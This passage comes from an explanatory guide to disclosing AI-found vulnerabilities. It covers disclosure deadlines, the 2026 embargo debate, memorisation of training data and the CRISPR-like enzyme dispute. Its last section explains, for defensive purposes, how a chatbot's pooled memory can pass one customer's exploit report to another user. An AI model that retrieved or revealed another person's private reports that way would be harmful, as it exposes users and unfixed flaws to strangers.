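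The dates don't show whether the first attackers found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone who knew. Independent discovery is at least plausible. *SoK*, a study of how AI has affected vulnerability research, describes three parties reporting the same PHP flaw within six weeks (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). But the timing of the mass attacks also supports Bagnall's view, since attackers can learn from a patch where to look.

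### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Since 2021, Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaces this with a single deadline that starts when Project Zero reports the flaw. It drops the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so Silvanovich thinks the wait created "a false sense of secrecy".

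Another, more practical reason is that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one. It will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws, but it will no longer change the publication date based on that.

Anthropic similarly explains its own change by saying that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines." It usually waits for the vendor's consent but may publish without it, for example if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor can't be reached.

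| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | None |
| If attackers are using the flaw | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days, with 7 more possible | May publish |
| If the vendor doesn't answer | The deadline stands | A coordinator after 15 days, then publication at the deadline | May publish or tell a coordinator |
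| If the vendor needs longer | Rare exceptions | 14 more days if it is making progress | Case by case |

Anthropic will agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. Its new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to those findings. Maintainers who receive them may want to know, such as the curl team, which received 45 reports from OSS-Scanner.

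OpenAI's approach sets no date for making a flaw public. This suits a vendor that is working hard on a difficult fix, but it puts less pressure on a slow one. Schneier accepted private reporting only if publication remained a real threat, and that threat is weaker without a date.

### A report made on 1 March 2027

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on 1 March 2027. The table shows what would happen under each policy.

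| Date | Under Anthropic's policy | Under Project Zero's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | Google's separate policy applies to such attacks |
| 16 March | Anthropic goes to a coordinator if the maintainer hasn't answered | No change |
| 31 March | Publication | No change |
| 14 April | Publication, if the maintainer asked for the 14-day extension and got it | No change |
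| 30 April | | Publication |

If the flaw were of medium severity, Anthropic's date would move to 15 April and Project Zero's would stay the same.

If the maintainer releases a fix early, on 21 March for example, Project Zero still publishes the details on 30 April, so users have 40 days to install the update before then. The maintainer has a good reason to hurry, because each day it saves gives users another day to update.

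Anthropic's dates are harder to work out. It aims to share details after the deadline or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, but it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". If a patch came out on 21 March, the full details would come out on 20 April. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity said the same two statements in an earlier version of the policy were contradictory. They are compatible if Anthropic first announces that the flaw exists and later explains how to exploit it, but a maintainer should ask what Anthropic will publish on each date.

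Companies also don't always disclose a flaw by the deadline they published. Garrity, of the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck, counted ten findings that Anthropic hadn't disclosed after 90 days, and 168 more that would reach 90 days within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue reports of high and critical severity. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

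### Should severe flaws have shorter deadlines?

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix severe flaws, presumably because an attacker who finds one can do more damage. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines. A flaw's severity affects how much harm it could do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. It may be sensible for a vendor to leave a minor flaw until later, but attackers can find it just as easily in the meantime.

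The expected harm from waiting depends on both the chance of an attack and the damage it would do. If two flaws are equally easy to find, the one that lets a stranger take over a computer is more urgent. But publishing too early also does more harm when the flaw is severe. Anthropic's policy is to release information about the worst flaws first if the deadline passes without a fix. Since severity makes both mistakes more harmful, the choice of date depends more on how fast the vendor can produce a fix.

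Project Zero can use a single deadline partly because it reports only serious flaws. Someone who finds hundreds of minor bugs would have more reason to set different deadlines for different levels of severity.

With tiers, someone also has to decide how severe the flaw is. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, so a maintainer who lowers a rating from high to medium gains 15 days. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of outside security firms for 1,868 findings and shows that they matched in 88% of cases. Many of the disagreements were between critical and high, which share a deadline. The two ratings fell on opposite sides of the line between high and medium for only 95 findings, about 5%. Maintainers might disagree with Claude more often than the firms did, because projects have their own rules about what counts as critical.

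### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

The case for shorter deadlines rests largely on rediscovery, and a simple formula shows how much depends on its rate. Let *r* be the chance that somebody else finds the flaw in one period, such as a month, and let *t* be the number of periods. The chance that nobody finds it in one period is 1 − *r*, and the chance that nobody finds it in any of them is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The chance *P* that somebody does is therefore:

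P = 1 − (1 − r)^t

In 2017, researchers at RAND estimated a rate of 5.7% a year for vulnerabilities that people were keeping private. For 90 days, *t* is 90/365, or about 0.247, so *P* is 1 − 0.943^0.247, or about 1.4%. The table compares this with the result for an invented rate of 20% a month.

| Rediscovery rate | Over 30 days | Over 60 days | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND, 2017) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
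| 20% a month (illustration) | 20% | 36% | 49% |

At RAND's rediscovery rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time by about one percentage point. That reduction hardly seems to justify publishing a flaw the vendor hasn't fixed. If the rate is 20% a month, the same cut lowers the chance from about 50% to 20%.

Even the old estimate was uncertain. Herr and Ablon (2017) warned in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the estimated rate can change significantly with the length of time examined. The research discussed here includes no comparable figure for 2026, but Bagnall estimates that people report maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. If all those repeat reports arrived within 90 days, which Bagnall doesn't say, the formula would give a rate of about 13% a month. The true rate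 of rediscovery could be higher, because attackers who find a bug don't report it.

The rate also varies a lot between flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten small or cheap models on vulnerabilities that other AI systems had found, giving each model the files that contained the flaw. There were 21 vulnerabilities that every model found, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP, and 11 that no model found, nine of them in C. Scanning the same files repeatedly helped, and spreading the scans across different models helped more. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested stronger models on six harder bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found only two and Claude Opus 4.7 found one. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these results probably understate what someone could find today.

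If the library in report A is written in C, a cheap scan might miss the bug, but people have been looking for missing length checks with ordinary tools for decades. Finding the flaw in report B takes no AI, so the shop should assume that somebody else has already found it.

The formula assumes the chance of rediscovery is the same every month, but the kernel's developers see several researchers report the same bug "often on the same day". This could happen if many people run a new model on the same code as soon as the model comes out. Most of the risk would then fall in the first few days, so moving a deadline from 90 days to 30 would avoid less of it than the table suggests. *P* also includes rediscovery by honest people, who do no harm by sending the vendor a second report.

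### The 2026 dispute over embargoes

Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports at OpenStack, asked on the public mailing list oss-security in April whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with language models. His question began the thread in which Bagnall later posted. OpenStack allows embargoes of up to 90 days, but Stanley wrote that its process was "bursting at the seams". He said that handling so many reports in private was leading to more accidental leaks, and that making them public would let more people help with the fixes.

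Willy Tarreau (2026), a longtime kernel maintainer, replied that "Embargoes now play against security", because users remain exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. Tarreau was already releasing each fix at once and removing unnecessary details from its notes. Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat, which distributes Linux, added that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues during embargoes. Greg Kroah-Hartman (posting as greg k-h, 2026) said this happened at the kernel within a few days, before developers could merge a fix.

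The argument continued in May on the Linux kernel mailing list, where Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI is public. He argued that a bug isn't a secret if somebody can find it with more or less standard AI tools. Tom's Hardware reports another complaint about private lists: people who report bugs can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates.

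In *Documentation*, the thread about the new rule, Tarreau (2026) supported the rule with an experiment. He used a model on his own computer to search the kernel's networking code for one class of bug, and it found a recently published bug without any hint. He had also seen about one duplicate report a day during the previous week.

The Linux kernel's security rules now require anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, but they must not publish the reproducer. They should mention that they have one and send it privately if a maintainer asks. Tarreau's reason for keeping it private is that unskilled attackers, who depend on other people's code, do the most damage. Skilled criminals may have known about the bug for months.

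For bugs that aren't yet public, the kernel's developers may delay releasing a fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. They count from the start of the release process, when a fix already exists. Anthropic allows seven days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, but it counts from when it reports the flaw, so the maintainer has to write the fix in that time.

Joshua Peisach (2026) objected in the same thread that a bug anyone could find is different from a bug people know about. Announcing a bug tells a large audience where to look, even if the announcer means no harm. Tarreau answered that so many people were now searching for bugs with AI that this distinction no longer helped.

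On oss-security, a reporter posting as ROI AI (2026) was angry that OpenStack had made one of their serious reports public, and wrote, "If I had know[n] that would happen, I wouldn't have reported it." They had sent about a dozen reports, and said Stanley had yet to call any invalid or a duplicate. They also said they were using language models to collect security details that careless engineers reveal in bug reports and code reviews. A project that publishes against a reporter's wishes may lose future reports and help attackers who search its public records.

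Vendors warned Project Zero that if it shortened its deadlines immediately, attackers would learn about unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a vendor might fix a mild flaw with a deadline before a worse one that had none, or decide it couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening its deadlines in stages.

People on both sides of the embargo debate point to overloaded maintainers. If a report is public, Stanley's colleagues can share the work, but two volunteers with a public, unfixed flaw have to rush. Stanley also passed on a colleague's objection that AI services are slow and expensive, so the argument that anyone could find the same bug with enough time and money proves little. Some participants also worried that chats about embargoed bugs might be used to train the models. In the end, Stanley advised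 colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

The duplicates show that honest researchers with similar tools find similar bugs, but not how often attackers find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3%, roughly the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues likewise found no clear change in the time between disclosure and attack. Such records omit unnoticed attacks, but so far they show no rush to exploit AI-found bugs in particular.

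The kernel's compromise seems sensible for a project with many capable developers, because they can share the work of fixing the bug while the information most useful to unskilled attackers stays private. It is less convincing for a small library, where going public may attract more attackers than helpers.

### Whether vendors can keep up

Lbath and colleagues also measured how long fixes take, using 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives vendors 120 days. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days. At that pace, most of these vendors would miss a 30-day deadline. But the median is so close to the limit that vendors may be taking whatever time they have, in which case shorter deadlines would speed them up.

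Faster repairs are possible. In 2026, Google Chrome's median repair time was between 36 and 45 days for outside reports, and between 16 and 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. But Chrome has a large security team, and the library in report A may have two people who work on it at weekends.

Anthropic's dashboard appears to show a much larger backlog. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629, about 12%. It would be easy to conclude that 4,458 proven vulnerabilities remain open, but the figures don't show that, for several reasons:

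- "Disclosed" here means that Anthropic told the maintainers. Most of the details are still private.
- Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings directly to maintainers, without a check by an outside firm, and some may be false positives.
- Other findings are duplicates, or real bugs that the maintainers don't plan to fix, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach the code.
- The total mixes old reports with new ones. It includes findings that Anthropic logged on 31 October, two days before the count.

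The figure of 629 patches calls for similar caution. A released patch protects only those who install it. Garrity also noticed that some patches in Anthropic's records seemed to predate the company's reports of the bugs, so other people may have found those bugs first. The dashboard also doesn't give the typical time to a fix, which would be the most useful figure for judging a 30-day deadline.

Lbath and colleagues separated the findings by how they reached the maintainers, who had fixed 25% of those that outside firms had checked and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Maintainers had fixed 94% of the reports from Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder, but there were only 87 of them. The programmes' reports differ in age, severity and accuracy, so the way they were sent can't explain the whole gap. The user's report in report A describes one tested crash clearly, which makes it much more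 like a Big Sleep report than one of several thousand.

### Which of these rules an assistant can follow

The companies' deadlines bind only the companies, and OpenAI's policy explicitly gives nobody any rights. The user in report A doesn't start a deadline by describing the crash in a chat, so the assistant would be wrong to say that the bug will become public in 30 days.

The assistant should first look for rules that already bind the reporter. The user may have agreed to an embargo or accepted a bounty programme's confidentiality terms, and the maintainers may have published their own policy. The kernel's rule on AI-found bugs applies to anyone who reports a kernel bug, including someone who asked an assistant to search the source code. It doesn't apply to an image library, whose maintainers may still want an embargo.

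Even for the kernel, the rule on bugs identified with AI assistance can be hard to apply. If the user found the crash by chance and the assistant only explained it, it is unclear whether the user identified the bug with AI assistance. The assistant can suggest asking the maintainers privately, because the user can still make a private report public later but can't take back a public one.

If the library has no policy, the user can propose a date. Sixty days seems a reasonable opening offer for report A. It matches Project Zero's deadline from February 2027, and it gives volunteers twice as long as Anthropic would for a severe flaw. That extra time is fair because a single user can't offer the maintainers as much help as Anthropic can. In a report sent on 1 March, the assistant might suggest this wording:

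> I'd like to publish a short description of this bug on 30 April, without the file that causes the crash. If you release a fix sooner, we could agree on an earlier date. If you're working on a fix and need longer, please let me know. I'll write to you immediately if I hear that anyone is exploiting it.

This plan takes four ideas from the policies: a date set at the start, a possible extension for a vendor that is making progress, a faster response to attacks and a private reproducer. The 60 days should run from the day the maintainers receive the report. If the user talks to the assistant on 1 March but the maintainers receive the report on 20 March, the 60 days end on 19 May.

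When the date arrives, the assistant still shouldn't publish anything itself, because the user may have agreed to an extension in an email the assistant hasn't seen. If the user asks for help with a public description, the assistant can first ask whether the maintainers have released a fix and whether they know that publication is coming. If there is no fix, it can draft a description that tells people how to protect themselves, for example by not opening pictures from strangers, and leaves out the colour table.

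These periods are all too long for report B, because the shop can switch off the order page within minutes while it works on a repair. If the shop ignores the customer, they can go to a coordinator or the data protection authority instead of publishing the trick, which would expose the other customers' orders to many more people.

For report C, a deadline can apply only to the details of the flaw. Once the developer has fixed it, the user can reasonably describe how text from another account appeared on their screen, but the stranger's letter must stay private no matter how long ago the embargo ended.

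## Keeping the report out of what the model learns

The oss-security list's argument about embargoes began partly as a question about training. In April 2026 Stanley wrote that companies running language models add users' prompts to their training data, which presumably makes the same information easier for other users to find. Stanley asked whether short embargoes would help, since there must be "some inherent lag in this process, but how much?" Until someone knew how long the lag was, Stanley was inclined to keep language models away from patches and advisories for embargoed flaws.

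Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) replied that people should assume any use of a cloud service breaks an embargo. The only exception was a local model, which runs on the user's own computer. Bachmeyer was worried about theft rather than training, because if people routinely discussed embargoed flaws with cloud assistants, an attacker who broke into one service could read many of them.

Bachmeyer's rule is stricter than many projects' own habits. Private reports are often stored on GitHub or in a cloud mailbox, which attackers could also break into. But everyone involved in the case has agreed to use those services, so a reporter under embargo should get their agreement before using a cloud assistant too.

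Both also worried about rediscovery, which Bachmeyer called the biggest risk. Tim Shephard (2026), who had reported several flaws to OpenStack, argued later in the thread that leaks through AI use were only part of the problem, because maintainers also had to fix old weaknesses before attackers found them with the same AI tools.

### From one user's chat to another user's screen

For report A to reach a stranger through training, all of these things would have to happen:

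1. The user describes the flaw in a chat, and the application sends the text to the developer's servers.
2. The developer keeps the chat long enough to put it in a training set.
3. The developer selects it for training, which depends mostly on the type of account and the user's settings.
4. The text gets through the filters. A filter for personal details might catch a phone number in report C, but "the colour count isn't checked" looks like ordinary programming talk, and rather useful talk at that.
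5. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text slightly better. The developer doesn't put a copy of the chat in the model, but the model may become able to reproduce parts of it.
6. The developer releases that model.
7. Another user writes a prompt that draws the text out, perhaps by asking how a picture could crash the library.

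Stanley's lag is the time from the first step to the sixth. It can vary because a company might train on recent chats shortly before a release or on much older ones. Suppose a developer collects chats until the end of March and releases the new model in July. If the user typed report A on 1 March and the maintainers received it the same day, the 60-day embargo would end on 30 April, more than two months before the release. If the user typed it on 1 April, it would be too late to be included in that model's training data.

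So a short embargo helps against leaks through training, but not against the break-in that worried Bachmeyer. The lag helps least with report C, because the stranger's letter has to stay private long after any model comes out. It helps most with report B, because the trick with the order number stops working once the shop has repaired its website.

### What the developers' terms allow

Stanley's premise is true of some accounts and false of others. The table shows the main terms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by the end of 2025. All three companies revise their terms fairly often, so an assistant should check the current page before telling a user what applies.

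| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Trains on new and resumed chats if the user's privacy setting allows it | Trains unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | May train while "Keep Activity" is on |
| Storage for personal accounts | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise deleted chats go within about 30 days | Deleted chats usually go within 30 days | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen; 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off |
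| Feedback buttons | Stores the whole conversation and may train on it | May train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | Reviewers may read the feedback and the chat sent with it |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | No training outside the customer's organisation without permission |
| API, through which other software uses the model | No training by default | No training by default | No training on paid use; may train on free use in most countries |

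The feedback row matters for report C because a thumbs-down also submits the stranger's text, which may be used for training. The user can ask the developer in the security report to keep the chat out of its training data.

In report B, the customer has no setting to change. The shop's contract determines what happens to the chat, and a shop that built its chatbot on a free API service might be handing over customers' messages for training without realising it.

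An assistant usually can't see these settings either, so it shouldn't promise that a chat "won't be used for training". It could instead say, "I can't see whether your account allows training on this chat. You can check in your privacy settings before you paste the crash file."

### Why models memorise some text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. A sentence that appears once among trillions of words usually has only a slight effect on the model's predictions, but when it appears hundreds of times, reproducing it exactly becomes a good way to predict what comes next. Studies before 2025 found that memorisation increases with repetition and model size, and that including more of the original text in the prompt makes the rest easier to recover.

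Those studies also showed that the danger was real. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers extracted large amounts of training text from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by repeatedly prompting it with different opening words. In other studies, researchers got models to reveal people's names, addresses and phone numbers.

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot released in December 2020, is an older example of the risk of training on private chats, but it is poor evidence of how much a modern model would memorize. Its maker, Scatter Lab, had built it from messages that people had submitted to a relationship-advice app. Users soon found it repeating names and addresses, and the company withdrew it within weeks. Lee Luda also chose replies from a stored collection of real messages, so some of these leaks were probably copied directly from that collection.

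A security report can be repeated more often than its author realises, because each new message is sent with the earlier ones. A trace pasted at the start of a 30-message conversation might appear in 30 separate requests. If the developer turned every request into its own training example, the model would be trained on the trace 30 times.

### Measuring memorisation with exposure

*Exposure* is a measure of how strongly a model favours a secret it saw in training over similar secrets it didn't see. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced it in 2019. A tester puts a random secret into the training data, such as "the test code is 482913". After training, the tester asks the model how probable it finds that sentence with each possible code, and ranks the codes from most to least probable. Then:

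exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With six digits there are 1,000,000 candidates, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 0 bits |

Each extra bit halves the number of codes an attacker would have to try to find the right one. At rank 1, the model assigns the true code a higher probability than any of the 999,999 others, which would be very unlikely by chance. The model's ranking is almost no help to the attacker if the true code is at rank 500,000.

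If the model learned nothing, the true code is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that its exposure is at least *k* bits is then about 1 in 2^*k*, so a result of 10 bits or more would happen by luck about once in a thousand tests.

The measure is less suited to a real vulnerability, because nobody can pick one from a numbered list of candidates. A model could also remember none of the report's sentences and still learn that the library doesn't check the colour count. The exposure of the user's exact words might then be low, even though a stranger could still learn about the flaw by asking the model the right question.

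### Does one appearance matter?

Most reports will appear in a training set once or a few times, so results on heavily repeated text are weak evidence about them. The evidence on text that appears only once is more reassuring. Researchers often study such text with *membership inference*, which means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Du and colleagues report that under rigorous conditions, existing tests do no better than random guessing on text from *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training. Each text usually appears only once at that stage, and the variety of the other material dilutes its influence.

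Early studies seemed more alarming because of a design mistake. They compared older texts, which were in the training data, with newer ones, which weren't, so a test could succeed just by distinguishing old texts from new ones, without detecting whether the model had trained on a particular text.

*Fine-tuning*, the later training that shapes a model for particular tasks, carries more risk because the datasets are much smaller and developers often train on them several times. Du and colleagues also describe successful membership tests on preference data, which record the answers people prefer. A chat collected through a feedback button could well end up in this kind of data, so it might leave a stronger trace than it would in pre-training.

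Even for pre-training, "no better than guessing" describes the tests available so far. Some newer methods can tell whether a whole document was in the data by combining weak signals from many sentences, and others train hundreds of comparison models. A long conversation about a crash gives the first kind more signals to combine than a single sentence would.

Newer work on extraction also treats memorisation as probabilistic, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a memorised passage correctly on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A single failed attempt to extract a report is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. However, an attacker also has to know how the passage begins and recognise the right ending, and someone who has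 never seen the report knows neither.

Average results can also hide a few exceptions. If one report in a million were easy to extract, the average would still be good, despite the serious problem for the person who submitted that report. Du and colleagues cite researchers who argue that testers should look for the private passages a model is most likely to have memorised.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

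In September 2026 a dispute in biology showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model has learned from someone's chats. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system comes from viruses that infect bacteria, and its DNA repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

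Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that uses RNA as the pattern for making DNA. From these they picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Anthropic announced one of them and named it ART. It combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Nobody had shown what it does.

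Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) relays the newspaper's account. Anthropic considered the repeats to be the new part, but Mestre said "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago." The team hadn't published its findings, but it regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre feared that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

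Mestre thought the real question was whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, which also relays the Times report. In Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* (2026), Mestre said he would stop using Claude and recommended looking for alternatives.

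Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. This doesn't answer Mestre, whose work was unpublished. Anthropic also said that its molecular biology team had no access to user transcripts and that it hadn't trained Claude on any, which does answer him. The denial of training is broader than Anthropic's consumer terms require, since they allow training on chats when users permit it, but Anthropic may have meant only the model that made the discovery. Outsiders can't check either version of the claim without the company's records.

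In October Mestre spoke to CNN for Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). According to Recul's summary of the interview, he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, and he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". But he didn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on considerably more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

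Some evidence supports this. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's technical report describes a first phase that ran "without human intervention" and a second in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

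Independent rediscovery is also plausible. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme at the centre of ART, and the bioengineer Seth Shipman told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." A search through thousands of candidates might well find one that a specialist had noticed by other means.

### What would distinguish a leak from a rediscovery

The match between two findings is weak evidence of a leak if it would also have been likely without one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude had a 90% chance of finding ART if it had learned from the team's chats and a 60% chance if it hadn't. Finding ART then multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who had thought a leak 10% likely should now think it about 14% likely. Different evidence could move that figure much further:

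| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic trained on the team's chats | The chats are in the training data, or Claude's output contains an arbitrary detail from them, such as the word "jumbotrons" |
| Someone at Anthropic read the chats | Access records show that a person opened them before or during the search |
| Scientists steered the search | The prompts or the choice of candidates pointed towards this kind of system |
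| Claude rediscovered ART | The same search succeeds with a model whose training data exclude the chats |

Claude's use of the nickname would be evidence that it had seen the team's work, because nobody can derive the nickname from viral DNA. The published accounts don't mention Claude using it. Repeating a mistake from the team's drafts would be equally good evidence, since independent researchers are unlikely to make the same odd mistake.

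Rerunning the search with a model trained without the chats could also help. If that model found ART, the discovery could be explained without the leak. A failure by an older model would be weaker evidence, because the model might just be less capable. The best comparison would be to train the same model again without the chats, but that would cost far too much for most disputes.

Dates are much easier to check. Mestre's team had used Anthropic's models for three years, but Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed training on ordinary chats only since autumn 2025. Even then, they cover only chats that users started or resumed after accepting the terms. An auditor could check when the team discussed the repeats, which settings it had chosen, and when Anthropic stopped collecting data for the model. A chat that took place after collection stopped cannot have influenced the model through training.

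The maintainers in report A could use the same reasoning. Suppose a second person, using the same assistant, reports the same crash two weeks after the first. If the developer hasn't released a new model in the meantime, the second report can't be a leak through training. If it has, the maintainers can compare arbitrary details in the two files. Any colour count above 256 triggers the bug, so it would be suspicious if both files used 347, though less so if both used a round number such as 300.

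### Keeping reports out of training

Developers can use a classifier to mark conversations that seem to describe an unfixed vulnerability, then leave those conversations out of the training data. The classifier should mark the chats where they are already stored, because copying them to a separate store would create the collection of exploits that Bachmeyer expected attackers to go after. It will also miss some reports, such as a chat in which the user never realises that a crash affects security. Excluding the marked chats deprives the model of useful debugging examples, although the developer could allow a chat back in once the flaw is public, if the user's settings permit it.

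Removing duplicates helps with the reports that the classifier misses. The software has to look for near-copies as well as exact ones, because a user may have asked for five drafts of the same email. Another option is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can change the model, usually by adding noise during training. Du and colleagues consider it effective against membership tests but warn that it can make the model less useful.

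A developer can test whether these measures work by planting test strings. For example, it could create 100 accounts with training turned off and type a different random code into each. Only about one code in 1,000 should reach an exposure of 10 bits by chance, so even three or four of the 100 doing so would suggest that the opt-out has failed. The developer also needs 100 accounts with training turned on for comparison. If none of those codes reaches 10 bits either, the test is too weak to detect a leak, which is quite possible when each code appears only once. The strings should be meaningless, because planting a real exploit could teach it to the model.

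Deleting a chat helps only if the developer hasn't already trained on it, because deletion doesn't change a trained model. Legal duties can also delay deletion. In 2025, a US court required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted because of a lawsuit by The New York Times. The user in report A should turn off training before pasting the crash, if the account allows it, and avoid the feedback buttons in that conversation.

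For embargoed work, using a local model avoids the risk that a cloud service will train on the report or expose it in a break-in. It may be less capable than the best cloud models, but the one on Tarreau's computer was good enough to find a recently published kernel bug. The user should still check which tools are connected to it, because a local model with web search can send the details of a flaw to a search engine in its first query.

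## Keeping the report out of other users' sessions

An exploit report can reach another user even if the developer excludes the conversation from training. The software around the model selects saved notes, documents and earlier messages for each reply. If it selects the wrong person's material, another user can read about an exploit that hasn't been fixed.

| Route | How a report reaches someone else | Main control |
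|---|---|---|
| Pooled memory | The assistant saves a note from one user's chat and looks it up in another's | Separate memory for each user |
| Document search | The search returns the closest match, whoever owns it | An access filter that the server applies to every search |
| Serving system | A mix-up sends one user's data in response to another's request | A check that the data belong to the person asking |
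| Group chats and shared workspaces | The assistant brings up something that one member told it privately | A check on everyone present |
| Public share links | A user publishes a conversation, perhaps by accident | Private by default, with a clear warning before publication |
| Tickets and summaries | Someone copies restricted details to a place that more people can read | The copy keeps the original's restrictions |

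### How report B could reach the next customer

Suppose the shop's chatbot keeps a list of "known issues" so that it can help customers faster, and that every customer's chat draws on the same list. Report B could then spread like this:

1. At 14:02 the customer says that changing the order number in a link brings up other people's orders.
2. When the chat ends, the model writes a note for future use: "Known issue: changing the number in an order link opens another customer's order."
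3. The application saves the note in the shared store, along with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning.
4. At 15:10 a second customer asks, "Why is my order link showing the wrong order?" The application computes an embedding of the question and looks for notes with similar ones.
5. The note is the closest match, so the application adds it to the prompt.
6. The chatbot explains the known issue, and the second customer now has the exploit.

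The exploit becomes retrievable at step 3. The second customer doesn't have to be an attacker. They also don't have to use the same words as the first customer, because the search matches by meaning. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a paper on this problem, *MemLeak* by Mudgal and colleagues, which has the term "cross-user semantic leakage" in its title.

An access check at step 4 would stop the leak. The application would save the note with a list of who may read it, in this case the shop's security team. When the second customer asks a question, the server would take their identity from their login and search only the notes they may read. It shouldn't rely on what the customer says in the chat, since anyone can type "I'm on the security team".

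Putting the report in a restricted ticket at step 3 and saving nothing to the shared list would be even better. The shop still needs the access check, because the model won't recognise every report. A customer who writes "your site showed me some other man's trainers" may seem to be complaining about a delivery.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar leak in a research group. An assistant learns one scientist's methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the assistant summarises the playbook and reveals unpublished work. It had saved whatever improved its performance and had no way to separate what was safe to share from what wasn't.

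General-purpose assistants usually avoid pooled memory. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account. Mem0, a memory service that companies can build into their own assistants, keeps everyone's memories in the same database and filters them by a user identifier that the company supplies. If the shop saves its known issues under one identifier that every chat uses, the filter will return the note to every user, even though it is working as designed.

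### Searching without an enforced filter

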